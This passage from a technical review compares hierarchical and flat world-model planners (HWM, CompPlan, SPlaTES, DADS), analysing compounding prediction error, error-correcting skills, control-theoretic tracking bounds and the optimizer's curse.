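| Franka arm: pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 70% |
| Franka arm: pick up a box and place it | 0% | 60% |
| Franka arm: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
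| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Unseen mazes, goal 5–8 cells away | 100% | 100% |
| Unseen mazes, goal 9–12 cells away | 84% | 95% |
| Unseen mazes, goal 13–16 cells away | 44% | 83% |

The robot-arm evidence is closer to ten cases per object than to fifty, because repeated attempts from the same start to the same goal nearly always ended the same way. Each object had 50 trials, five for each of ten pairs of start and goal. Across all the arm tasks, HWM either succeeded every time or failed every time on 21 of 27 pairs, and the flat planner did so on all 27.

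The extra parameters in HWM's second model do not explain its advantage, because enlarging the flat model lowered its success. On Push-T with goals 50 steps away, the flat model's success rate fell from 55% with 44 million parameters to 35% with 98 million, while HWM reached 78% with 94 million. Enlarging the flat model also lowered success slightly in the mazes. The size of HWM's advantage in the mazes is uncertain, though, because the original flat model scores 63% on the most distant goals in this control and 44% in the main results. HWM's lead there is therefore either 20 or 39 percentage points.

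In a second control, the experimenters trained a high-level model for the mazes that received the primitive actions of each chunk side by side, without compressing them into a macro-action. Success on the most distant goals fell from 83% to 37%, below either figure for the flat planner. Predicting in jumps was not enough to produce the gain here. The planner also needed a compact set of macro-actions to search over, although the uncompressed model may have predicted less accurately too.

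Jump length also mattered. In a separate test on the most distant maze goals, success rose from 50% with jumps of six steps to 77% with ten and 78% with twelve, then fell slightly to 75% with fourteen. The break-even condition could explain this curve if longer jumps help until each one becomes too inaccurate. But longer jumps also reduce the number of macro-actions in a plan, so easier search alone could explain the rise.

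The most informative experiment used a Franka arm. To move a cup, the arm must first reach the cup, which can make the scene look less like the goal picture. A planner that only reduces its distance to the goal may therefore take a *greedy shortcut*, such as moving the empty hand straight to its position in the picture. When the experimenters gave the flat planner a picture of the correct grasp for each task as an intermediate goal, its success rose from 0% to 80% for both objects. HWM also reached 80% with these pictures, compared with 70% and 60% for the two objects when it had to find its own subgoals.

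The flat planner's world model was therefore good enough for both halves of the task, but the planner lacked a suitable intermediate goal. Accumulated error probably does not explain its 0% score, because it planned only six steps ahead. At that distance, the low-level model was still more accurate than the high-level one, if the spacing was similar to that in the prediction test. A longer flat plan might have found the way round the shortcut, but it would also have accumulated more error, so the lack of an intermediate goal and accumulated error are not entirely separate problems.

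HWM's gain does not carry over to every world model, since Hi-LeWM, a similar hierarchical planner, failed to reproduce it.

### Jumpy world models

*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* describes a different kind of jump. Instead of the result of a chunk of actions, the model predicts where the agent will be at a random later time if it follows a given policy. Imagine a process that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ and otherwise continues. A *geometric horizon model* generates samples of the state at which the process stops. If S₁, S₂, … are the states the agent visits, the probability that the process stops somewhere in a set X is

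m(X) = (1 − γ) · [Pr(S₁ in X) + γ · Pr(S₂ in X) + γ² · Pr(S₃ in X) + …].

The average jump covers 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 50 for γ = 0.98 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The random stopping time lets the planner estimate a policy's value from sampled jumps, without simulating each step. This works because the policy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ, equals the average reward at the stopping state multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

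Training relies on a similar recursion. The training target is the next recorded state if the process stops after a recorded step, or the model's own prediction from that state if the process continues. The model can therefore use recordings of single steps to learn about states 100 steps away, even for policies that did not collect the data. However, because the model learns partly from its own output, errors can still build up during training, even though planning no longer requires long chains of predictions. Earlier models of this type were biased at long horizons for this reason.

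The paper's remedy is to make predictions over different timescales agree. A long jump should give the same distribution of states as a shorter jump followed, if the process has not yet stopped, by another long one. For example, if long jumps average 200 steps (γ = 0.995) and short ones average 50, then after the first step the process should end with the short jump about a quarter of the time and continue with another long jump the other three quarters. Training penalises the model for departing from this relation, but only in a minority of training examples, because errors in the short-jump predictions could spread to the long ones.

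A 2022 planner used geometric horizon models with four policies, sequences of two policies and jumps averaging five or ten steps. The new planner, CompPlan, uses a continuous range of policies, sequences of 3 to 24 policies and far longer jumps. Each policy tries to reach a particular subgoal. CompPlan samples many sequences of subgoals, simulates each one as a chain of jumps and picks the sequence with the highest estimated value. In the main experiments, it replans after every step.

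The tests came from OGBench, a set of simulated tasks for agents that learn from recordings. In these tests, a four-legged robot crosses mazes of three sizes, and a robot arm moves one to four cubes. CompPlan used five types of pretrained policy, which differ in how they learn to reach goals. With policies that imitate recorded behaviour, success on the three-cube tasks rose from 9% without planning to 92% with it. In the largest maze, the same type of policy improved only from 0% to 3%, so planning could not make up for policies that were too weak.

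The main comparison is between CompPlan and a planner that works one action at a time. That planner used a one-step world model with the same network design and training method, and took its candidate actions from the policy for reaching the final goal. On the long tasks, CompPlan's success was 201% higher in relative terms, averaged over policies and tasks. It was also 89% higher than that of a planner that used the jumpy model to choose a single policy instead of combining several.

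The 201% figure reflects two differences between the planners, so it doesn't isolate the error that the jumps avoid. The one-step planner chains more predictions, and it also has a poorer set of plans to choose from because all its candidate actions aim at the final goal, while CompPlan can consider a detour through a subgoal. The 89% gain over the single-policy planner also suggests that the choice of plans matters, since that planner made long jumps too.

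A more direct test compared jumpy models trained with and without the consistency requirement. For jumps averaging 200 steps, the requirement brought the predicted distribution of states closer to the real one in every task, by as much as 28% in the largest maze. Fewer predicted paths went through walls. Yet the average relative improvement in planning success was only 5%. The paper attributes this to the planner relying mostly on jumps of 50 to 100 steps, which were already accurate enough to rank the options. This is plausible but may be incomplete, since the maze planner's last jump averaged 200 steps with four of the five policy types.

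### Why success rates are a poor measure of model error

A planner can improve without any change in its world model, so a higher success rate alone does not show that less error has accumulated. Hierarchy also helps a planner avoid greedy shortcuts and gives it fewer decisions to search over. Some flat planners also fail because of how they score plans.

In their 2026 ICML workshop paper *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners in the style of LeWorldModel, a compact world model that learns from recordings without rewards. LeWorldModel's planner predicts the outcome of five blocks of five steps each. It scores a plan only by the distance between the last predicted state and the goal, as *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) explains. A planner that replans often may execute only the first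 part of such a plan. In that case, it chooses its actions based on a predicted state that it never directly tries to reach.

Vesessook and Yang changed the score to use the predicted state at the end of the part of the plan that the agent executes. This repaired performance on Push-T and on TwoRoom, where the agent moves between two rooms. Also scoring the states along the way substantially repaired performance on a broader set of standard tasks. A different score was thus enough to fix much of a problem that had looked like evidence of a bad world model. However, the first repair doesn't entirely rule out accumulated error as a cause, because a state earlier in the rollout depends on fewer chained predictions.

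Better scoring was not enough when the agent had to move away from the goal to reach a distant door. The best planner with a single score succeeded 26.5% of the time, while planners that used waypoints and a local controller reached 78.8% to 92.7%. As in the Franka result, an intermediate goal helped with a task on which the direct route is misleading. A simpler method that retrieved the nearest recorded example also did well, so the waypoints may not have needed a sophisticated high-level model. Changing the score can sometimes help with obstacles. In an example from *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026), a planner that used plain latent distance stopped near a wall, but one that used a different measure of distance with the same world model went through the doorway.

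Planning can also fail because the search misses a good plan. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, took tasks on which a flat planner had failed and used the world model to score a plan known to work. In 29 of 34 failures on Push-T with DINO-WM, the world model that HWM also uses for that task, the working plan scored better than every candidate the planner had tried. The planner would have chosen it if the search had found it.

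These Push-T tasks were only 30 steps long. When the goal was twice as far away, half of DINO-WM's failures became ones in which the model scored a failed candidate at least as well as the working plan. Prediction error therefore probably matters more at the distances where HWM's lead is largest. But the search also becomes harder with distance, so the growth of HWM's lead on Push-T from 5 to 44 percentage points doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

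A high success rate doesn't prove that a planner scores plans accurately either. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) executed the plans that flat planners had considered. In PointMaze, a navigation task, planning succeeded in 91% of episodes, yet the plan with the best score at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random candidate. Searching widely and replanning often helped the agent succeed anyway.

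### Recorded actions and chosen actions

HWM's prediction test avoids these complications by measuring prediction error directly. But both models received recorded actions, so the test measures compounding error but not exploitation. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that minimising the distance between the last predicted state and the goal does nothing to keep the actions or the predicted states within the training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* similarly notes that planners that follow the model's gradients can push the model into unfamiliar states, where errors compound.

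In the bound, e and e_k must cover any action the planner might choose. Suppose the jump model from the example has an error of 0.05 on recorded macro-actions but 0.2 on the ones the planner selects. Its bound then rises from 0.83 to 3.33, above the flat model's 2.09. Such an increase is plausible, because Caselli and colleagues measured a first-jump error about four times as large with inputs chosen by CEM as with recorded ones, although good plans that took another route may account for some of that difference.

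The flat model's error would probably rise under search too. A fair comparison would let each planner choose and execute its own actions, then measure how far each model's prediction was from the result.

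## Controllers that correct errors on the way to a subgoal

During execution, the low level of a hierarchy observes the real state at every step, so it can correct a movement that goes off course. Prediction tests on recordings don't measure this advantage. A model that predicts the result of a fixed sequence of movements has to account for every slip and push. If a skill corrects these as it runs, the high-level model only needs to predict where the skill will end up.

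### How much correction helps

Divide a long movement into segments, and let deviation(n) be the distance between where the agent is after n segments and where the plan put it. Suppose that

deviation(n + 1) = c × deviation(n) + d.

Here d is the deviation that each segment adds, and c is the factor by which it multiplies the existing deviation. If deviations are neither corrected nor amplified, c = 1, and with d = 0.2 five segments accumulate a deviation of 1.0. A controller that removes four fifths of the existing deviation in each segment has c = 0.2, and the deviation goes from 0.2 to 0.24 to 0.248. It never exceeds d/(1 − c) = 0.25, however long the movement is. In an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on a fingertip, uncorrected deviations grow, so c is greater than 1. With c = 1.5 and the same d, five segments would produce a deviation of about 2.6.

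The equation has the same form as the bound on compounding error, in which existing errors grow by a factor of up to L per step. That bound applies to a fixed sequence of actions. A controller changes the actions in response to what happens, so it can bring the factor below 1 even where the environment magnifies errors.

But correction does not reduce d, and a planner that exploits its model can increase it. If the search picks skills whose results the high-level model predicts badly, and d rises to 1, the limit rises to 1.25 with the same controller. Correction helps against exploitation only if the low level can still reach the state that the model wrongly predicted. That is possible in planners such as HWM, where the subgoal is a predicted state rather than a macro-action.

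### SPlaTES: skills with predictable results

Gürtler and Martius (2025), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Predictable Skills*, built a planner around this kind of correction. They argue that predicting many steps in one jump can't solve the problem in an unstable system, because a tiny difference at the start can make the same actions lead to very different results. Their method, SPlaTES (Stable Planning with Temporally Extended Skills), instead trains the low-level controller to behave predictably.

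The high level works with an abstract state s̄, which consists of two numbers for a four-legged robot in a maze and three for an arm that moves a block. The encoder that computes s̄ from the full state learns through reward prediction, so it tends to keep whatever the reward depends on. In the maze, it mainly preserved the positions of the robot and the goal.

A skill vector ā, with entries between −1 and 1, identifies each skill. A skill runs for 10 primitive steps on the arm and 50 in the maze. The high-level model predicts the total reward collected during the skill and a probability distribution over s̄′, the abstract state when the skill ends.

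The skills and the high-level model learn together while the agent acts. Different skills should lead to different places, but each skill should have a predictable result. The training objective combines these aims as the *mutual information* between the skill and its end state:

I(s̄′; ā | s̄) = H(s̄′ | s̄) − H(s̄′ | s̄, ā).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the skills available at s̄ lead to many different end states. The second is small when the end state is easy to predict from the chosen skill. A set of skills that all kept the robot still would be perfectly predictable but would score zero, because every skill would lead to the same end state.

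To turn the objective into a reward, SPlaTES uses the high-level model's own predicted probabilities p̂:

φ(s̄′) = log [p̂(s̄′ | s̄, ā) / average of p̂(s̄′ | s̄, āᵢ) over random skills āᵢ].

If the end state is ten times as likely under the chosen skill as under an average one, φ is log 10, or about 2.3. SPlaTES evaluates φ at every primitive step and rewards the skill for the change since the previous step. These changes add up to the final φ minus the initial one, so the skill gets frequent feedback without changing the objective. The skills learn to produce the outcomes that the model predicts, while the model learns from their actual results.

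The skill's policy receives the current state, the skill vector, the abstract state in which the skill began and the number of steps since then. The last two inputs let it correct errors. Suppose a skill should move the robot two metres east in 50 steps. The current position alone isn't enough to detect whether a push has moved the robot off course. The remaining movement also depends on the starting point, and the speed needed to complete it depends on the elapsed time.

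Each skill measures its progress from its own starting point, so the next skill does not automatically remove an error left by the last one. The high level handles that error by observing the new state and replanning. In the recursion, a skill keeps c below 1 only while it runs.

A skill must also leave the robot ready for whichever skill comes next. Training therefore evaluates a skill's final state by averaging over all possible next skills, which discourages arriving too fast or with the feet off the ground. This makes the agent more cautious, and Gürtler and Martius note that it moves somewhat more slowly than an optimal flat policy would.

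At the high level, a variant of CEM searches for a sequence of skills that covers the whole episode, up to 1,400 primitive steps. Each skill lasts 50 steps, so the longest plan has only 28 skills. The agent executes the first skill and then plans again.

### DADS: skills without a starting point

SPlaTES adapts its objective from DADS. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DADS as a way to learn skills before the agent has any task. DADS maximises the mutual information between the skill and the state just one primitive step later. Its policy receives only the current state and the skill, so it has no record of where the skill began.

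This was enough to produce steady behaviour. The four-legged robot rarely flipped over, and its path varied much less between runs of the same skill than with DIAYN, an earlier method that rewarded only diversity. When Sharma and colleagues planned over the skills, the robot stayed closer to its goals on average than with a flat planner, even when the flat planner's model had been trained on the test goal.

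In the recursion, DADS reduces d but leaves c near 1. If a push moves the robot sideways while it runs a skill for walking east, it keeps walking east along a parallel line. The DADS model also predicts one primitive step at a time, so a long plan still needs a long chain of predictions.

Gürtler and Martius showed the difference by giving the robot a fixed sequence of skills and applying a strong force for a single step. They ran each method ten times. With SPlaTES the robot returned to its predicted path, but with DADS it stayed off its path. The high-level planner did not replan, so the recovery must have come from the skills. Replanning at every step could help DADS recover too, but it takes more computation than many real robots have available.

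### What the SPlaTES results show about correction

The main experiments used two simulated robots. The arm had to move a block to a goal, in one version over a barrier. The four-legged robot had to walk through a maze, and in a harder version it had to push a block aside to reach one of the goals. The reward increased as the distance to the goal fell. Gürtler and Martius trained each method five times and compared SPlaTES with three others:

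- TD-MPC2, a flat agent that plans a few steps ahead and uses a learned value function to estimate later rewards.
- TD-MPC2 with hindsight relabelling, which also treats the place the agent reached as if it had been the goal.
- A version of DADS with the same low-level learning algorithm and high-level planner as SPlaTES.

Every method learned the ordinary block task. With the barrier in place, SPlaTES soon learned to lift the block over it, while TD-MPC2 kept pressing the block against the barrier's base. Hindsight relabelling led to a solution in fewer than half of the training runs. DADS learned to get the block over later in training, and only inconsistently, even though it replanned at every step.

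In the mazes, TD-MPC2 and DADS reached goals that the robot could get to by heading towards them and sliding along the walls. Only SPlaTES succeeded when the robot had to go a long way round an obstacle. In a separate test, HAC, a hierarchical method without a world model, had a success rate of zero throughout, even when the robot had weaker motors that made it less likely to flip over.

These failures look like the greedy shortcuts that made the flat planner fail on the Franka arm, so much of SPlaTES's lead may come from planning further ahead. Gürtler and Martius attribute the lead to better exploration and better *credit assignment*, working out which early choices led to a later reward. DADS also replanned in these tasks, so the push experiment doesn't explain why it did worse.

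To test credit assignment, Gürtler and Martius tried to distil SPlaTES into a flat agent. They waited until SPlaTES had stopped improving, then trained a TD-MPC2 agent on its experience. The two agents also took turns within episodes, so the flat agent visited places it might not have found alone. On the barrier task, the distilled agent was close to optimal. In the medium maze, its success rate was well below that of SPlaTES because it often failed to reach the goal exactly. In the large maze, it also got stuck behind walls again.

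The flat agent's *discount factor*, the weight it gives to later rewards, probably contributed. At the chosen value of 0.995 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. Higher discount factors made learning worse. TD-MPC2 also makes only short rollouts, so the drop after distillation is better evidence of difficulty learning from distant rewards than of compounding error.

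Gürtler and Martius ran *ablations* in the medium maze, changing one part of SPlaTES at a time. The results give more evidence about correction.

| Change to SPlaTES | Result |
|---|---|
| Hand-designed encoder instead of a learned one | Very slight improvement |
| No averaging over possible next skills | Performance fell by 15% |
| No starting state or elapsed time for the skill policy | Performance fell by about 45% |
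| Skills learned first, then frozen during planning | Low success rate |
| Skill reward only at the end of each skill | Success rate of about 5% |

Gürtler and Martius attribute the 45% drop to the loss of error correction. The drop is the most direct evidence that correction matters for the task itself, but the change may also have hurt performance in another way. The skill reward depends on the starting state, so a policy that doesn't receive that state will get different rewards in situations it can't tell apart. The poor result with frozen skills suggests that skills also need to learn from the situations the planner puts them in.

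None of the ablations tests for exploitation. Like Director, SPlaTES has some protection against it because the agent learns from its own failed plans. However, its search over whole episodes could still exploit any remaining errors.

### Guaranteed tracking in control theory

Control engineers have a counterpart to this design with a proven limit on how far the machine can deviate from the plan. *Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) describes a planner that uses a rough "abstract" model of a machine, a precise "concrete" model, and an *interface* that converts commands for the abstract model into commands for the concrete one. The paper's framework, *approximate simulation*, gives conditions under which the machine must stay close to the abstract plan.

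Kurtz, Wensing and Lin (2020), in *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances*, restate the conditions. Let x₁ and x₂ be the states of the concrete and abstract systems, y₁ and y₂ their outputs (such as position), and u₂ the abstract command. The engineer has to find a *simulation function* V(x₁, x₂) with two properties. It is never smaller than the distance ‖y₁ − y₂‖, and it falls whenever it is above a threshold γ(‖u₂‖), which increases with the size of the command. V can therefore never climb past the threshold, and the outputs always stay within

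ε = max{V at the start, γ(largest command)}.

For linear systems, the interface takes the form

u₁ = R u₂ + Q x₂ + K(x₁ − P x₂).

P x₂ is the full state that corresponds to the abstract state x₂, so the last term measures the deviation from P x₂ and steers against it. In the linear case, γ is inversely proportional to the rate at which the controller removes deviations. Other things being equal, faster correction therefore tightens the bound, much as a smaller c does in the recursion.

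Nonlinear systems are harder, and earlier solutions covered only special cases. Niu, Girard and Scarciotti (2026), in *Approximate Simulation-based Hierarchical Control of Nonlinear Systems*, give a more general procedure and apply it to an electrical power converter. Besides the error bound, they require the abstract model to preserve the behaviour the real system is capable of. The bound ensures that the real system can roughly follow any plan the abstract model permits, and the extra requirement is meant to keep the simplification from ruling out useful plans.

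*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) obtains a bound by treating navigation as a chase. The planner moves an imaginary point through space, and the real vehicle pursues it. The *tracking error bound* is the largest gap that can open between them when the point and the wind both move in the worst possible way and the vehicle responds optimally. Calculating this bound before the flight also yields the controller that keeps the vehicle within it.

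In their example, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables follows a point that moves at up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction. Wind adds at most 0.1 metres per second. The bound is 0.81 metres in each direction, and the planner enlarges every obstacle by that amount. The planner therefore treats any gap narrower than 1.62 metres as closed, even if the quadrotor would usually fit through it.

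The chase covers every plan that respects the speed limit, so a more thorough search can't find one that breaks the bound. This kind of guarantee therefore also limits the harm from exploiting the simple model's errors about motion.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends mainly on a known bound on the mismatch. Herbert and colleagues start from a maximum wind speed and equations for the quadrotor. They also assume that the controller knows the vehicle's state relative to the plan and the sensors detect static obstacles early enough to replan.

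Kurtz and colleagues show that the bound can fail when it omits a disturbance. Their simulated robot had to get through a narrow passage. With no disturbance, the theorem gave a bound of 0.2258, and the robot stayed within it. They then added a steady push, like a constant wind, without changing the bound. The robot left its supposedly safe region and hit the walls several times. Once they included the push, the bound rose to 0.6767, the planner chose a more cautious route, and the robot reached its goal.

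The vehicle also has to be able to keep up with the plan, or the gap between them may keep growing. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021), the later journal version of the method, handles this case with a bound that increases over time by a known amount. Such a bound can still be useful for a short flight, but eventually the safety margin may leave no room for a route.

A learned world model normally satisfies none of these assumptions. Researchers can measure its error on test data, but a search might find larger errors. SPlaTES therefore provides evidence of error correction in simulation but does not guarantee a maximum deviation. Its skills also plan over short ranges with a learned low-level model, which can itself be wrong.

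### Where correction fails

Some mistakes can't be undone. In the SPlaTES maze experiments, Gürtler and Martius ended an episode whenever the robot flipped over, because no method had learned to turn it back over. A small value of c measured during normal walking no longer applies once the robot is on its back.

A skill can also achieve its immediate aim and still ruin the plan. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the example of a robot that needs a hook to reach a distant block, but picks up the hook in a way that prevents it from reaching the block. The first skill has no error to correct, since the robot is holding the hook, as intended. The proposed planner, STAP, chooses how to carry out each skill based on the estimated success of the whole sequence. It also tries to avoid states unlike those the skills were trained on.

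A controller that corrects errors still can't reach a subgoal that is inside a wall or too far away to reach in time. SPlaTES reduces this problem by choosing among skills instead of specifying target states, because its high-level model learns the states in which the skills actually end. Partway through training, for example, the model gave some probability to the robot not moving at all, whichever skill it used. Gürtler and Martius suggest that this was because the robot was sometimes stuck on an edge or had its feet off the ground.

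## How the size of the search space affects exploitation

A planner that chooses among skills has far fewer plans to compare than one that chooses every primitive action. This could reduce exploitation even if the model's predictions are no more accurate, because a search through fewer plans is less likely to find one whose value the model badly overestimates. A simple calculation supports this idea, but learned planners often violate the calculation's assumptions.

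### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner scores several plans, and each score is the plan's true value plus a random error that averages zero. If the planner picks the plan with the highest score, it is more likely to pick one whose error is positive, so the chosen plan's score tends to overstate its true value. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest score is 0.85 on average, so anyone who takes it at face value should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The average disappointment is smaller when the true values differ. It is 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected these two figures from 0.22 and 0.00 in the original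 paper. The chance of picking the best option is 33% with equal values, 73% at one standard deviation and 98% at three.

An overestimated winner isn't always a bad choice. Among three equal options, the choice costs nothing even though the winning score is too high. Let err(p) be the predicted value of plan p minus its true value. If the planner picks p when the best plan was p\*, then p must have had at least as high a score, and so

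true(p\*) − true(p) ≤ err(p) − err(p\*).

The planner therefore loses value only if the model overestimates the chosen plan relative to the best one. An error that raises every plan's score equally causes no loss.

*The Optimizer's Curse* proposes adjusting the scores with Bayesian methods, which pull each one towards a prior expectation. If all the scores are equally reliable and share the same prior, this lowers the top plan's score but doesn't change which plan is chosen. To change the choice, the planner has to know which scores are less reliable, and disagreement within an ensemble is meant to indicate this.

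### Counting plans

Suppose now that there are N plans, each with a Gaussian error that has mean zero and standard deviation s. Let M be the largest of the N errors. For any positive number t,

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(t·M)] ≤ N · e^(t²s²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because the largest of N positive terms is never more than their sum. Taking logarithms and setting t = √(2 ln N)/s gives

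E[M] ≤ s · √(2 ln N).

This is an upper bound, and it is loose when there are few plans. For three independent errors, the bound is 1.48s, while the true average is 0.85s. For 30, the bound is 2.61s and the true average is about 2.04s.

Suppose an agent has four possible actions and a task takes 20 steps. A flat planner chooses among 4²⁰ plans, or about 1.1 × 10¹², and the ceiling is about 7.4s. If the agent instead has four skills that each last five steps, it chooses among only 4⁴ = 256 plans, and the ceiling is about 3.3s. The search space is billions of times smaller, but the ceiling is only about 2.2 times lower, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans. Skill plans lose this advantage if the errors in their scores are about 2.2 times as large as those for flat plans.

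The exact factor is √5 because each skill lasts five steps. If there are as many skills as actions, skills that last k steps divide the ceiling by √k, however long the task is. A larger set of skills lowers the ceiling less. With 100 skills, there are 10⁸ plans and the ceiling is about 6.1s, not far below the flat planner's.

Errors 2.2 times as large are quite possible. A recording of 1,000 steps contains 1,000 examples of a single step but only 200 separate examples of a five-step skill. If error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, a fifth as many examples makes the error √5 (about 2.2) times as large, which is exactly the break-even factor. This is a rough illustration, since a jump can also be easier or harder to learn than a chain of steps for other reasons, but it shows how the two harms combine. Compounding error raises s, and the size of the search space determines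 how much of that error the planner can turn into a high predicted score.

### Where the calculation fails

Two flat plans that differ in one action out of 20 usually have similar predicted outcomes and similar errors, so a trillion plans may behave like a much smaller number of independent ones. The ceiling still holds, but the largest error is probably well below it. Skill plans tend to differ more from each other, so the true advantage of having fewer of them may be smaller than 2.2.

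Real planners also search only a small part of a large space. A CEM search with 300 samples and 30 rounds scores 9,000 plans. If these were independent random draws, the ceiling would be about 4.3s, much closer to the 3.3s for a planner that checks all 256 skill plans. But CEM refines its candidates each round, so it can move towards an overestimated plan that random sampling would almost never find. Tian and colleagues found that success on Wall fell as CEM ran for more rounds. There, this guided search mattered more than the number of samples in any one round.

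The Wall failures also show that model errors aren't always random, since any plan with overly large actions could benefit from the flaw in the training data. Cutting the number of plans to 256 helps a great deal, but only if none of them exploits a flaw like this. The choice of which plans remain can therefore matter more than their number.

### Shorter horizons as a restriction on policies

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analysed another way to restrict a planner, which is to plan with a discount factor γ lower than the task's own, γ₀. A lower γ gives less weight to distant rewards and so shortens the planning horizon. This cannot improve the plan if the model is perfect, but it can if the model is estimated from limited data.

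They explained this by counting policies. For fixed rewards, let Π be the set of policies that would be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so Π contains a single policy if there are no ties. Raising γ never removes a policy from Π, and for γ close enough to 1, Π contains nearly all possible policies. With ten states and two actions, it then contains at least 256 of the 1,024 policies, unless every state offers the same maximum reward. With a longer horizon, errors in the model can therefore make more policies look optimal, much as a more flexible curve can fit more of the noise in a set of measurements.

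With probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost by planning in the estimated model is at most

(γ₀ − γ)R / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)] + 2R/(1 − γ)² · √[ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / (2n)].

R is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of observed outcomes for each action in each state. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which falls as γ rises. The second is the loss from the model's errors, which rises with γ and falls with more data. The number of policies again appears in a logarithm under a square root. But the second term also grows with the horizon through (1 − γ)², because errors have more time to affect the total reward. A shorter horizon therefore limits both accumulated error and the choice of policies, so its benefit cannot be attributed to reduced exploitation alone.

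Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions, where γ₀ was 0.99. They estimated models from 5 to 50 short recordings. The best planning discount factor averaged well below 0.99 and rose with the amount of data. They found a similar pattern when a tree search used an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of futures. An intermediate search depth did best, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

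Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, consider the earlier bound loose because it ignores the structure of the problem. For example, if actions barely affect which state comes next, a short horizon reduces performance only slightly. Their results also suggest that short horizons may be especially useful when the agent can't observe the full state, as is common with camera images.

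### From short horizons to a fixed set of skills

Much of this argument also applies to skills. If a designer fixes a finite set of skills in advance, one can treat each skill as an action and count the policies that choose among them. With enough independent examples of every skill from every state, the same kind of proof gives an upper bound on how much value the planner loses compared with the best policy over those skills.

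The counting argument doesn't limit how bad the best available policy is. Jiang and colleagues could calculate the largest possible loss from a shorter horizon, but a set of skills might leave out every good solution. The proof also holds only if the set of policies doesn't depend on the model's data. Many hierarchical planners learn their skills or macro-actions from the same data as the high-level model, so the simple count doesn't apply to them directly.

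*Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both the benefit and the risk of a small set of skills in a grid world with four rooms. With one well-chosen skill per room, a learning agent found a nearly optimal policy from little experience. Adding more good skills made the result worse for the same amount of experience, although a good policy was still available. With randomly chosen skills, the agent failed even with a million samples. The agent learned without a world model, so the test doesn't measure exploitation, but it shows that a small set is useful only if it contains good choices.

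### Merging states

A high level can also simplify the problem by treating many states as one. Exact merging is rarely possible, because no two situations in a complex environment are quite alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore studied merging states that are only nearly identical. The later work by Abel and colleagues combines merged states with skills that can start anywhere in a merged group and stop when the agent leaves it. One of its bounds is

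L ≤ (ε_R + |S| · ε_T · R_max)/(1 − γ)².

L is the value lost by the best policy that the merged states and skills can express, measured from the worst starting state. The bound requires every group to have at least one skill that behaves almost optimally from each state in that group. The reward this skill collects must be within ε_R of the optimal amount, and its discounted probability of ending in any particular state must be within ε_T of the optimal one. |S| is the number of original states, and R_max is the largest reward.

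The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.95, a maximum reward of 1, 100 states, ε_R = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.001, it allows a loss of 44, although no policy can have a return above 20. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives a tighter bound, which is about 13.4 in this example.

Both versions concern the best policy available, not the one a planner picks with a faulty model. Lobel and Parr restate a general result about the planner's choice. The loss is at most the model's underestimate of the best policy's value plus its overestimate of the chosen policy's value, and so at most twice the largest error in the model's value estimates. A more thorough search can't push the loss above this limit, but the largest error is normally unknown for a learned model.

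Merging states can remove an opportunity for exploitation. Suppose a room has 100 positions and a wall on its east side, and a detailed model wrongly predicts that the robot can walk through the wall from one position. A flat planner will send the robot there, because the predicted chance of success is 100%, compared with 90% for the door. A high-level model that treats the room as a single state and averages over its positions predicts only a 1% chance of getting through the wall, so a planner using that model chooses the door.

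Merging can also create an error that the detailed model didn't have. Suppose the door opens only with a key, and the merged state doesn't record whether the robot has it. The robot had the key in 80% of the recorded attempts, so the model predicts an 80% chance of success for going straight to the door. It predicts the same chance after a detour to fetch the key, but a discount for the delay lowers the value of that plan from 0.80 to 0.72. So a robot without the key will go straight to the door and fail. Replanning doesn't help, because the robot is still in the same merged state, where the same plan looks best.

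Under the bound, going straight to the door is a poor skill for this group of states because it works from only some of them. A skill that checks for the key and fetches it if necessary would satisfy the condition. Gumbsch and colleagues suspected a similar loss of information in Director's goal code.

In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a related risk for planners that measure distance to a goal in latent space. An encoder that keeps only what it needs to predict the next state might give the goal and a decoy the same latent state if the difference between them never affects what happens next. Even a perfect search could not then tell them apart. Ordinary training doesn't force the encoder to discard such details, so this outcome is possible but not expected.

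### Continuous macro-actions

Counting plans works for four skills, but many planners use macro-actions made of continuous numbers. Compression still reduces the number of dimensions of these plans. A plan of 20 actions with two numbers each has 40 numbers, while a plan of four macro-actions with four numbers each has 16. If each number could take ten clearly different values, this reduction would lower the ceiling from about 13.6s to 8.6s.

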